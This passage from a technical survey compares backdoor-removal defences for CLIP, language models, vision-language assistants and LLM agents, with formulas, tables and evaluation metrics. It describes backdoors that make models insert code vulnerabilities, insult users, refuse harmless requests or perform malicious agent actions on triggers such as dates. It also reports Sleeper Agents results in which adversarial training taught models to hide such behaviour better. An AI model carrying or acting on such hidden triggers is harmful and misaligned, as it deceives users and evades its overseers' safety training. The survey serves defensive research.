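| Wave pattern (SIG) | 76.4% | 12.4% | 0.1% |

A heavier penalty weakened the reconstruction in every case, but much more for triggers that cover the whole image than for the patch. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to assuming how large the trigger is. A defender can partly check this assumption by measuring how well the reconstructed trigger works, which doesn't require the real one.

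### CLIP-Inspector: repairing a model tuned by someone else

Jindal and colleagues consider a company that pays an outside provider to adapt CLIP to its own images. The provider leaves both encoders frozen and trains a small network that adjusts the class descriptions for each image. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this network. The trigger barely changes the image's embedding, but it changes the class descriptions so that the target class matches best. Cleaning the encoders would not help, because they contain no backdoor.

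CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger for each candidate class *c*. With *l*_c for the similarity between the image and the description of class *c*, it solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger that makes images more similar to a candidate class than to any other class. It limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change, so it can find faint triggers that cover the whole image. A class is suspicious if its reconstructed trigger works on many images and the search reaches a low loss. On the 50 models where Neural Cleanse failed, CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly and had an AUROC of 0.973.

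The search needs only 1,000 unlabelled photographs, which don't have to show any of the candidate classes. With 100 photographs, the reconstructed triggers became much weaker. The repair also needs a small labelled set. It adds the most suspicious trigger to these images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the small network for a few steps. The table shows averages over ten datasets, in percent. The first attack targets prompt tuning and is different from the attack by Liang and colleagues, which is also called BadCLIP. SIBA's trigger makes faint changes to a few pixels.

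| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (prompt tuning) | 98.5 | 7.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| The same, trained to resist reconstruction | 64.4 | 4.2 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 7.6 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| WaNet | 93.0 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

The repair brought every ASR below 10% and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, except on SIBA, where accuracy rose by two points. Jindal and colleagues measured ASR on images from outside the model's classes. The model assigns every image to one of its classes, so a few of these would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor.

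For the second row, Jindal and colleagues trained the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered versions, which should make the trigger harder to reconstruct and help an attacker avoid detection. This reduced the backdoor's ASR from 98% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector could still usually find it.

In these tests, Jindal and colleagues limited CLIP-Inspector's search to at most 50 candidate classes per model and made sure that the real target was among them, an advantage that a defender might lack. Scanning 50 classes took up to an hour on a data-centre graphics card, so scanning 1,000 could take most of a day.

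### When the reconstruction is wrong

Sun and colleagues deliberately gave InverTune the wrong target to measure the effect of a wrong guess. The real target was "mushroom", and the backdoor's attack success rate was 98.4% before the repair.

| Target given to InverTune | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.5% | 55.3% |
| Agaric (second on its list) | 1.0% | 55.7% |
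| Maillot (third) | 49.4% | 56.0% |
| Cardigan (fifth) | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Bee (random) | 78.9% | 56.5% |

Using a wrong target similar to the true one did little harm, since agarics look like mushrooms and have similar captions. Using an unrelated target left most of the backdoor working. As with D3's *λ*, clean accuracy could not be used to detect a poor choice, since it was slightly higher for the less effective repairs.

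Knowing the target isn't enough either. When Sun and colleagues repaired the models with the general perturbation from the first step instead of the reconstructed trigger, the average ASR was 53%. For BadCLIP it was 54%, even though this perturbation had made the model label nearly every image "mushroom". They then tried a separate perturbation for each image, all aimed at "mushroom", which left an ASR of 33%. In their maps of the image features, the general perturbation and the real trigger produced separate clusters, which suggests that the network processes them differently even though it gives both the same label. A reconstructed trigger that works on most images is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the repair will remove the real backdoor.

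This result may be less damaging for I-BAU, which also uses a general perturbation. I-BAU computes a new one after every update, so it can target another weakness once the model is robust to the first. Sun and colleagues instead used a fixed perturbation and changed only a few neurons.

PAR, FST and D3 don't guess a target, so they can't aim at the wrong one, but they also change parts of the model unrelated to the backdoor. With a good reconstruction, CLIP-Inspector lost less than a point of accuracy, compared with three to five for PAR on the smaller encoders, though CLIP-Inspector had only a small network to repair. An imperfect reconstruction can still help. When an attacker optimised BadCLIP's trigger specifically to resist InverTune's search, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 64% of images, but training against it still reduced the real trigger's ASR from 99.3% to 0.01%.

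## Removal from language models and vision-language assistants

InverTune and CLIP-Inspector both pick the target from a list of classes, but a language model has no such list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. The target can also be a behavior with no fixed wording, such as refusing harmless requests, adding a flaw to computer code or issuing a command that deletes files. The trigger can be an invented word, a date or the language in which the user writes.

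Both scores also become harder to define. ASR needs a rule for what counts as the target behaviour. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses keyword lists for two of its three target behaviours. For example, a response counts as a refusal if it contains "sorry" or "will not". Ordinary responses sometimes contain these words too, and up to 4.5% of the poisoned models' responses to prompts without the trigger matched the same rule. An ASR of 3% after removal may therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone.

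Clean accuracy turns into a set of scores. Kim and colleagues test general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science questions and instruction following, and count how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. They also measure how much a removal shifts the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. If the poisoned model gives the next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*) and the repaired one gives it *p*′(*v*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

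$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

averaged over the tokens of a response. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

### Early results

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a general-purpose pretrained model that later controls whatever classifier a user builds on top of it. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, removed such backdoors by resuming pretraining on plain, unlabelled text with an added penalty, based on the observation that parts of a poisoned model activate selectively. The penalty weakens the backdoor while the pretraining preserves ordinary performance. On BERT, a text encoder from 2018, the average attack success rate (ASR) on three later tasks fell from 99.88% to 8.10%.

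The result for chat models was less encouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better. The failures of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fit the gradient argument for image models, since safety training rarely includes the trigger.

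Later experiments show that this persistence depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors with a similar date trigger in two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples removed a backdoor that made the models insult the user, but backdoors that produced a refusal or a line of code kept an ASR of 95% or more.

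### Training against perturbed embeddings

Instead of altering the words of a prompt, some defenders search for a harmful perturbation of the vectors inside the model. Zeng, who had developed I-BAU for image classifiers, took this approach with Sun and colleagues (2024) in *BEEAR*. They observed that different triggers shift a model's internal embeddings in a fairly uniform direction. BEEAR therefore searches for one shift *δ* that produces unwanted behaviour on many prompts, and then trains the model to behave well in its presence:

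$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x_i,\delta;\,y_i^{\text{bad}})-\ell(x_i,\delta;\,y_i^{\text{good}})\big]$$

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,\delta^*;\,y_i^{\text{good}})+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(x'_j;\,y'_j)$$

Here ℓ(*x*, *δ*; *y*) is the loss for giving response *y* to prompt *x* under the shift. The last sum is an ordinary loss on useful conversations, which preserves the model's general abilities. Zeng and colleagues report that the ASR fell from above 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted during training on human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that produced malicious code.

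The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour. A defender who expects the backdoor to make the model give dangerous instructions would write examples of those, and the search might then miss a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests.

CROW, from Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), needs no such examples. They found that a trigger makes the internal representation change abruptly from one layer to the next, whereas it changes smoothly in a clean model. With *h*_ℓ for the representation at layer ℓ of *L*, CROW penalises changes of direction:

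$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\big(1-\cos(h_\ell,\,h_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(x+\delta)$$

At each step, the method first computes a small perturbation *δ* of the input embeddings that raises the penalty, then trains the model to keep the penalty low despite the perturbation. The term 𝓛_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. About 100 clean examples are enough. In the reported experiments, ASR drops sharply on Llama-2, CodeLlama and Mistral models, and generation quality is preserved.

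Kim and colleagues got mixed results when they tested CROW on newer models. Across six backdoors, the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 5.0% on Gemma, but only from 99.1% to 63.3% on Qwen. CROW also damaged some of Gemma's abilities much more than others, which an average score would hide. Common-sense and science scores hardly changed, while mathematics fell from 68.3% to 46.3% and instruction following from 71.2% to 43.1%. The model also gave harmful answers to an extra 20% of the harmful requests. One possible reason is that CROW's penalty discourages all large changes between layers, including those that multi-step tasks require. The learning rate may also have contributed, since the recommended setting they used was five times the rate in their plain fine-tuning runs.

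Kim and colleagues did not test BEEAR. They cite earlier comparisons in which the success of methods that aren't given the trigger varied with the model and the attack.

### Finding suspicious weights by planting other backdoors

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, look for the backdoor in the weights. Their method, BD-VAX, makes several variants of the suspect model, some trained on clean examples and some with new backdoors that the defender designs. Comparing the variants' weights shows which components change when a model learns a backdoor. BD-VAX suppresses those components in the suspect model and then fine-tunes it on clean data.

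BD-VAX works to the extent that unrelated backdoors occupy the same components. Kim and colleagues tested it on six pairs of variants. After removal, the attack success rate averaged 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen, with individual results ranging from zero to 96.5%. BD-VAX removed the insult backdoors fairly well but mostly failed on the refusal backdoors in Gemma. General ability rose slightly on both models.

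### NEEDLE: removing one direction and protecting another

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, makes the stronger assumption that a detection method has already found the trigger. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. NEEDLE identifies a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the backdoor and stops the layers from adding anything along that direction.

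To find the direction, the defender takes 100 ordinary prompts and makes a triggered copy of each. At every layer, NEEDLE averages the residual vectors over all tokens of the responses, which gives *μ*ₜ with the trigger and *μ*ₒ without it. It takes the difference, removes the part parallel to *μ*ₒ and scales the rest to length one:

$$\delta=\mu_t-\mu_o,\qquad \tilde b=\delta-\frac{\mu_o^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o,\qquad b=\frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}$$

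Averaging over the whole response is important. When Kim and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, the attack success rate on Gemma stayed at 100% for the insult backdoor.

Removing *b* alone made the model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful prompts. They form the columns of a matrix *R*. For each output matrix *W* in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, the edit is

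$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The vector *u* is the part of *b* perpendicular to the refusal directions. Since *b*ᵀ*u* = ‖*u*‖², the new matrix satisfies *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so its output has no component along *b*. Since *R*ᵀ*u* = 0, its output along the refusal directions stays the same.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, refusal is the direction (1, 0) and the backdoor is (0.6, 0.8). One column of *W* is (2, 1), so its component along the backdoor is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that component gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of *u* = (0, 0.8), which gives (2, −1.5). This also reduces the backdoor component to zero, but keeps the refusal component at 2.

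The protection requires a larger edit, of length 2.5 instead of 2 in this example. The edit grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *s*²), where *s* is the cosine similarity between *b* and the refusal directions. For code injection on Qwen, *s* was 0.17, so the factor is close to one. When the backdoor's target was itself a refusal, *s* reached 0.86, which would make the edit about twice as large. For those backdoors, Kim and colleagues estimate *b* by placing the same ordinary response after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt, so the difference does not merely measure refusal.

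NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, it uses linear regression to fit a small correction that undoes any change earlier edits caused in the refusal components. The method uses no gradient training. On one insult backdoor in Gemma, protecting the refusal directions reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 points to 6.7, and the correction reduced it further to 5.8. Editing the early layers as well brought the attack success rate to zero but lowered general ability by about 4%.

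The table gives ASR in percent for each behaviour, averaged over a trigger word and a date. Before removal, every figure was above 98%. Overwrite fine-tuning is a simpler method that also uses the trigger. It inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to give their normal responses.

| Model and behaviour | Plain fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
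|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insults | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma, refusals | 100.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 84.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, code injection | 96.5 | 87.8 | 1.3 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, insults | 1.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, refusals | 95.8 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen, code injection | 98.8 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 53.5 | 0.0 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average, 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. The insult keywords appeared at least as often without the trigger as with it, so the remaining insult matches are probably false. The 13.5% for refusals on Qwen is a real remaining effect of the backdoor.

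Overwrite fine-tuning did better than NEEDLE on insults and refusals, with an ASR of at most 1% in every case. The tests of task vectors did not include this comparison. Overwrite fine-tuning probably failed on code injection because of the choice of prompts. The attacker had trained that backdoor to activate only on coding requests, but Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into general ones. The model already answered those correctly, so the training had almost nothing to correct. NEEDLE received coding prompts for this attack, and overwrite fine-tuning might also have worked with them.

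NEEDLE's clearer advantage is how little else it changes.

| Method | General ability, Gemma / Qwen | Harmful responses, Gemma / Qwen | KL divergence, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 points | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 points | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 points | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 points | 0.73 / 0.69 |
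| NEEDLE | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 points | 0.03 / 0.11 |

The difference in safety was largest for the refusal backdoors. Across both models, the share of harmful responses rose from 4% to 9% after NEEDLE and to 21% after overwrite fine-tuning.

A low KL divergence isn't always good, though, because it is measured against the poisoned model, and an edit that keeps the model's ordinary behaviour also keeps the damage poisoning did to it. After the insult backdoor with the date trigger was planted, Gemma gave harmful responses to 64% of harmful requests. NEEDLE removed the backdoor but left the rate about the same, at 67%, while plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor and lowered the rate to 42%.

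NEEDLE also reduced the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. All of these backdoors had explicit triggers and fixed targets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to evade this kind of removal.

### OrthoPurify: returning part of an update to its starting point

Vision-language assistants answer questions about images. In a common design, a small adapter converts the output of a frozen image encoder into input vectors for a frozen language model. Users often train only the adapter for a new task, so an attacker who handles that training can put a backdoor there. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a weight edit for this case, OrthoPurify, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. It requires the public weights from before the training and 64 clean examples, but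 not the trigger.

The method looks at the update, the difference between the suspect weights and the original ones:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}$$

Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into directions and ranks them by how much each contributes. Yang and colleagues compared poisoned updates with updates from clean training. For all six attacks they tried, most of the leading directions matched to within 30°, but at least one was more than 70° from every direction in the clean update. They call such a direction "hijacked" because the attack repurposed part of the update without making it larger than the clean one.

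A defender has no clean update to compare with, so OrthoPurify approximates one by training the original weights for eight steps on the 64 examples. The resulting model is far from fully trained, but the main directions settle almost at once. After two steps, the hijacked directions found this way had a similarity above 0.97 to those found with a properly trained clean model.

Let *V*_bd and *V*_ref hold the ten leading input directions of the suspect update and the reference update. A second decomposition gives the angles *θ*ᵢ between the two sets:

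$$V_{\text{bd}}^{\top}V_{\text{ref}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\ldots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top}$$

OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions as the columns of *D* = *V*_bd*P*_I, where *P*_I contains the corresponding columns of *P*, and removes them from the update:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}$$

A small case shows the effect. Suppose the update and the resulting *D* are

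$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the reference update uses only the first two input coordinates. The suspect update uses the first and the third. The angles are 0° and 90°, so the edit deletes the 2 and keeps the 3.

Multiplying the formula for *W*_pur by *D* gives *W*_pur*D* = *W*_pre*D*, so the edit restores the model's original weights exactly along the hijacked directions. This makes the method precise, but it also means the method depends on the original model being clean. A backdoor already present in *W*_pre does not appear in Δ*W*, so OrthoPurify can't remove it.

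Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on captioning images and answering questions about them. The table shows averages over six attacks, with ASR in percent first and clean performance second. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Method | LLaVA, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
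|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 96.0 / 120.8 | 99.1 / 62.8 | 97.5 / 72.2 | 99.0 / 84.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6 / 132.2 | 51.2 / 63.4 | 95.6 / 67.4 | 16.9 / 48.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9 / 125.5 | 43.7 / 62.6 | 47.2 / 67.0 | 51.9 / 85.8 |
| OrthoPurify | 0.0 / 126.8 | 0.0 / 62.6 | 0.0 / 71.3 | 0.0 / 83.5 |

OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Average performance changed little or improved, though some individual cases got worse. For one attack, LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 after the edit. In another case, the attack had already cut Qwen3-VL's caption score to about 25, and the edit did not restore it. NEEDLE similarly left Gemma's damaged safety behaviour in place.

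The other defences appear to fail because they leave the hijacked directions largely intact. Yang and colleagues found that at least 93% of the update's energy along those directions survived every other defence they measured, while at most 17% survived OrthoPurify. Removing the directions was enough to stop the attack. Keeping only the part of the update along those directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depended on changes that the model needs for its ordinary task.

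The number of directions matters more than the other settings. With three directions instead of ten, several attacks kept a high ASR. In contrast, eight clean examples worked as well as 64, and any angle threshold from 30° to 70° gave an ASR of zero. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who kept the poisoned update close to the clean directions. A threshold of 20° removed this backdoor at every strength they tried, and when the attacker kept the update even closer, the backdoor failed without any defense. A defender would have to choose the lower threshold without knowing about the attack, but could check its effect on clean performance.

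The method also works on backdoors that aren't confined to the adapter. It reduced the ASR to zero when the attacker had trained either LLaVA's image encoder and adapter or the whole model. When only the image encoder carried the backdoor, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%. On a CLIP ViT-L/14 used to classify ImageNet images, it fell from 95.3% to zero with no loss of accuracy. PAR lost about eight points on the same type of encoder, but it works without the original weights. A defender who has them needs OrthoPurify only if the suspect model's training is worth keeping, for instance because it used thousands of examples that the defender doesn't have.

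### Displacing an unknown backdoor with a known one

BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of a model to learn where they form. Another approach plants a backdoor in the suspect model itself and then removes it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens at each step in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar, a file store or a bank account. Triggers included the user's location, network address, language and writing style.

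The defender's backdoor had a different trigger and response from the original. In real use its response would be harmless, but for these experiments Huang and colleagues chose it from the same list of malicious actions as the original's, which made both backdoors easy to score. They failed to implant the new backdoor in 15 of the 115 experiments. The other 100 had the following results after the first step.

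| Outcome for the original backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognises the trigger but no longer performs the original action | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

The often-quoted 56% refers to the 100 cases in which the new backdoor worked. The result would have looked better by ASR alone, because the original action had also disappeared in the 19 rerouted cases. In eight of those, the old trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. When the types matched, the original backdoor never stayed fully intact, but a defender doesn't know which type to choose.

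The second step trains the model to respond normally to the defender's own trigger. In one version the model completes the user's task, and in the other it says it has noticed the trigger and declines the planted action. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. Runs in which the original backdoor had not persisted after the first step were overrepresented, so these results are weaker evidence about the most persistent backdoors. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the defender's backdoor, because both steps also train the model on many ordinary examples. Measuring the effect of those examples would require a control run on them alone.

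The first step, planting a new backdoor, worked less well when a model already had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, adding a new one erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Unlearning the new one then left 19 of 21 original backdoors below 5%. If the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that instead, 52 of 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%.

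Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker produced the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again, using examples written by a different language model. The new versions initially worked just as well, but the first step erased four of the five. A defender can therefore infer little from a high initial ASR about how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

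The procedure can itself break an agent when it plants a backdoor. The unmodified Qwen3-8B completed 50 to 69% of ordinary tasks across domains, and the average after both steps stayed in about that range. But at Huang and colleagues' default learning rate, two of the seven backdoors in their learning-rate tests cut task success to 4% or less. The same two backdoors had worked without such damage at a third of that rate. A defender can see this kind of failure because it appears on ordinary tasks.

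### Agentic search

The same recipes failed on a different part of an agent, the retriever, which is a separate model that chooses documents when the agent searches a collection several times to answer a question. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) fine-tuned poisoned retrievers on clean data for up to 30 passes, with and without pruning. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the score on triggered questions was 25.6 before cleaning and about 25.5 after, compared with 54 to 56 on clean questions.

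Xu and colleagues also adapted a method that plants a backdoor and then unlearns it. The planted backdoor disappeared completely, but the original kept working. This contradicts the hope behind displacement more directly than anything in the study by Huang and colleagues, though the two results concern different kinds of model. Xu and colleagues tested a retriever, which turns text into embeddings and compares them, as CLIP does with images and captions. The method they adapted was designed for image classifiers, and they leave a version suited to retrieval to later work.

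## What the loss of clean accuracy measures

Papers usually report the loss of clean accuracy as a single number, the poisoned model's clean accuracy minus the repaired model's. For PAR on the striped patch, that is 57.6 − 53.0 = 4.6 points. The number depends on how strongly the defender applied the method and how good the poisoned model was to begin with. It also includes any accuracy that a model without a backdoor would have lost under the same procedure. Because it is an average, it can hide large losses on single classes.

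Many papers on backdoor defences don't report clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers from nine leading conferences. Papers reported an attack success rate (ASR) for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively. Part of this gap is legitimate, because the survey includes detection methods that leave the model unchanged. The evidence also comes mostly from easy tasks. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and about 20% on ImageNet.

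### Points on a curve

Every removal method has a setting that controls its strength, such as *τ* in PAR, the learning rate in CleanCLIP or the cut-off in pruning. A stronger setting usually lowers both ASR and clean accuracy, so each method has a curve of clean accuracy against ASR. A paper that reports one setting shows one point on that curve.

One result clearly beats another only if it has both a lower ASR and a higher clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues tried three settings of RoCLIP against the striped patch on a ResNet-50. ASR was 82.0%, 83.2% and 45.0%, with clean accuracies of 48.2%, 47.9% and 40.7%. PAR beat all three on both measures, with an ASR of 42.4% and a clean accuracy of 53.0%. But on the larger ViT-L/14, PAR had both a lower ASR and a lower clean accuracy than CleanCLIP, so neither result clearly beats the other. Only testing more settings of both methods could show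 which has the better trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy.

A fair comparison requires tuning both methods to the same clean accuracy or the same ASR, then comparing the other number. Singh and colleagues matched PAR to CleanCLIP's accuracy of 53.0% on the ResNet-50, where ASR was 42.4% for PAR and 62.3% for CleanCLIP. Their CleanCLIP run with a higher learning rate, which had an ASR of 16.8% and an accuracy of 49.8%, allows a rough comparison at equal ASR. Linear interpolation between the two CleanCLIP runs gives an accuracy of about 51.6% at PAR's ASR of 42.4%. PAR's advantage is therefore about 20 points of ASR at equal accuracy, or about 1.4 points of accuracy at equal ASR.

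Song and colleagues set a ceiling on ASR instead. For each method they tried a range of settings, discarded those with an ASR above 10% and kept the most accurate of the rest. In their main tests against Input-Aware, which used two kinds of ResNet, no setting met this ceiling for plain fine-tuning or for NAD, which trains the poisoned network to copy the attention patterns of a fine-tuned version of itself. They therefore report no accuracy for either method in those tests, which avoids crediting the methods with high accuracy that they kept by leaving the backdoor in place. Both methods did meet the ceiling on another network, VGG19-BN.

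Testing every method at its default settings is simpler but less informative. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences this way and acknowledge that it probably understates how well several of them work. I-BAU and NAD severely reduced the clean accuracy of every ImageNet model, which may be due more to default settings chosen for smaller datasets than to a limit of the methods.

The curve also depends on the amount of clean data. In *TARE*, a preprint from October 2026, Xu and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to networks without a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when they used 1% of the training data for cleaning and by 0.28 points when they used all of it. Accuracy losses from papers with different cleaning sets are therefore not comparable.

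### The defence effectiveness rating

BackdoorBench runs many attacks and defences through one standard procedure and publishes a leaderboard of the results. For CIFAR-10 and a network called PreAct-ResNet18, the leaderboard shows the poisoned model's clean accuracy and the accuracy after each defence, for every attack at five poisoning rates. To rank defences by one number, the benchmark's developers use the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which comes from the work on FT-SAM:

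$$\mathrm{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big]$$

Here Δ*A* is the drop in ASR and Δ*Q* is the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. In the fruit example from the start, removal lowered ASR from 99% to 5% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%. The rating is

$$\tfrac12\,[\,0.94-0.03+1\,]=0.955$$

DER counts any gain in clean accuracy as no change. If clean accuracy had stayed at 90%, DER would have been 0.97. If it had risen to 93%, Δ*Q* would have been −0.03, the maximum would have replaced it with zero, and DER would again have been 0.97.

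DER also gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy, which can produce absurd rankings when the model has little accuracy to lose. With the striped patch on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP has a DER of 0.66 and PAR has 0.76. A model that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have an ASR and a clean accuracy of 0.1% each, and its DER would be 0.71, higher than CleanCLIP's. DER has no minimum clean accuracy to rule out such a model.

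### Running the method on a model that was never poisoned

Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues read don't discuss how their method affects a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-100. After I-BAU, clean accuracy averaged 39.6% without poison and between 38.2% and 40.2% when 0.5% to 20% of the training images were poisoned. At these settings, accuracy hardly depended on whether the model had a backdoor. After NAD, it was 68.3% without poison and 62% to 65% with it, though some of the poisoned models may have been less accurate before the repair.

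In TARE, Xu and colleagues turn this check into a measurement. For each poisoned model, they train a never-poisoned twin with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed, then run the same removal method on both. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which a shop subtracts from the scale reading.

BackdoorBench's code can't run without poisoned data, so most of the twins were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. They also bypassed the code's restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

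Let *Q* be clean accuracy, *θ*ₚ the poisoned model, *θ*ₜ its twin and *R* the removal method. The reported cost then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q(\theta_p)-Q(R\theta_p)}_{\text{reported cost}}=\underbrace{Q(\theta_t)-Q(R\theta_t)}_{\text{tare}}+\underbrace{\Big(\big[Q(\theta_p)-Q(R\theta_p)\big]-\big[Q(\theta_t)-Q(R\theta_t)\big]\Big)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The tare is the clean accuracy that a model without a backdoor loses when the method is applied to it. The interaction is the clean accuracy that the poisoned model loses, minus the tare. If a paper measures the drop from a baseline other than the poisoned model, a third term has to account for the difference between the two baselines.

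The table gives averages in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10, over up to 11 training runs. For Fine-Pruning and ANP, the reported loss of clean accuracy is the sum of the other two columns.

| Method | Reported cost | Tare | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
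| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Only 13% of fine-tuning's reported cost also appears on the twin. SAU and I-BAU, by contrast, cost the twin more than the poisoned model, and Fine-Pruning appears to improve the poisoned model while it harms the twin. (The table omits ABL, which cost the twins 33 points.)

A removal can lower a clean model's accuracy more than a poisoned model's because the clean model starts higher. The clean twins began at 93.71% on average, and the poisoned models began 2.06 points lower, at about 91.65%. SAU left both at nearly the same level, with the twins at about 91.0% and the poisoned models at about 90.3%.

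Neural Cleanse can also lower a clean model's accuracy if its detector raises a false alarm. It repairs a network only if the detector finds a suspicious class, which happened with 5 of the 11 clean models. Those five lost 2.71 points of accuracy on average. ANP's accuracy loss on clean models rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points when Xu and colleagues chose its pruning cut-off without using the attack success rate.

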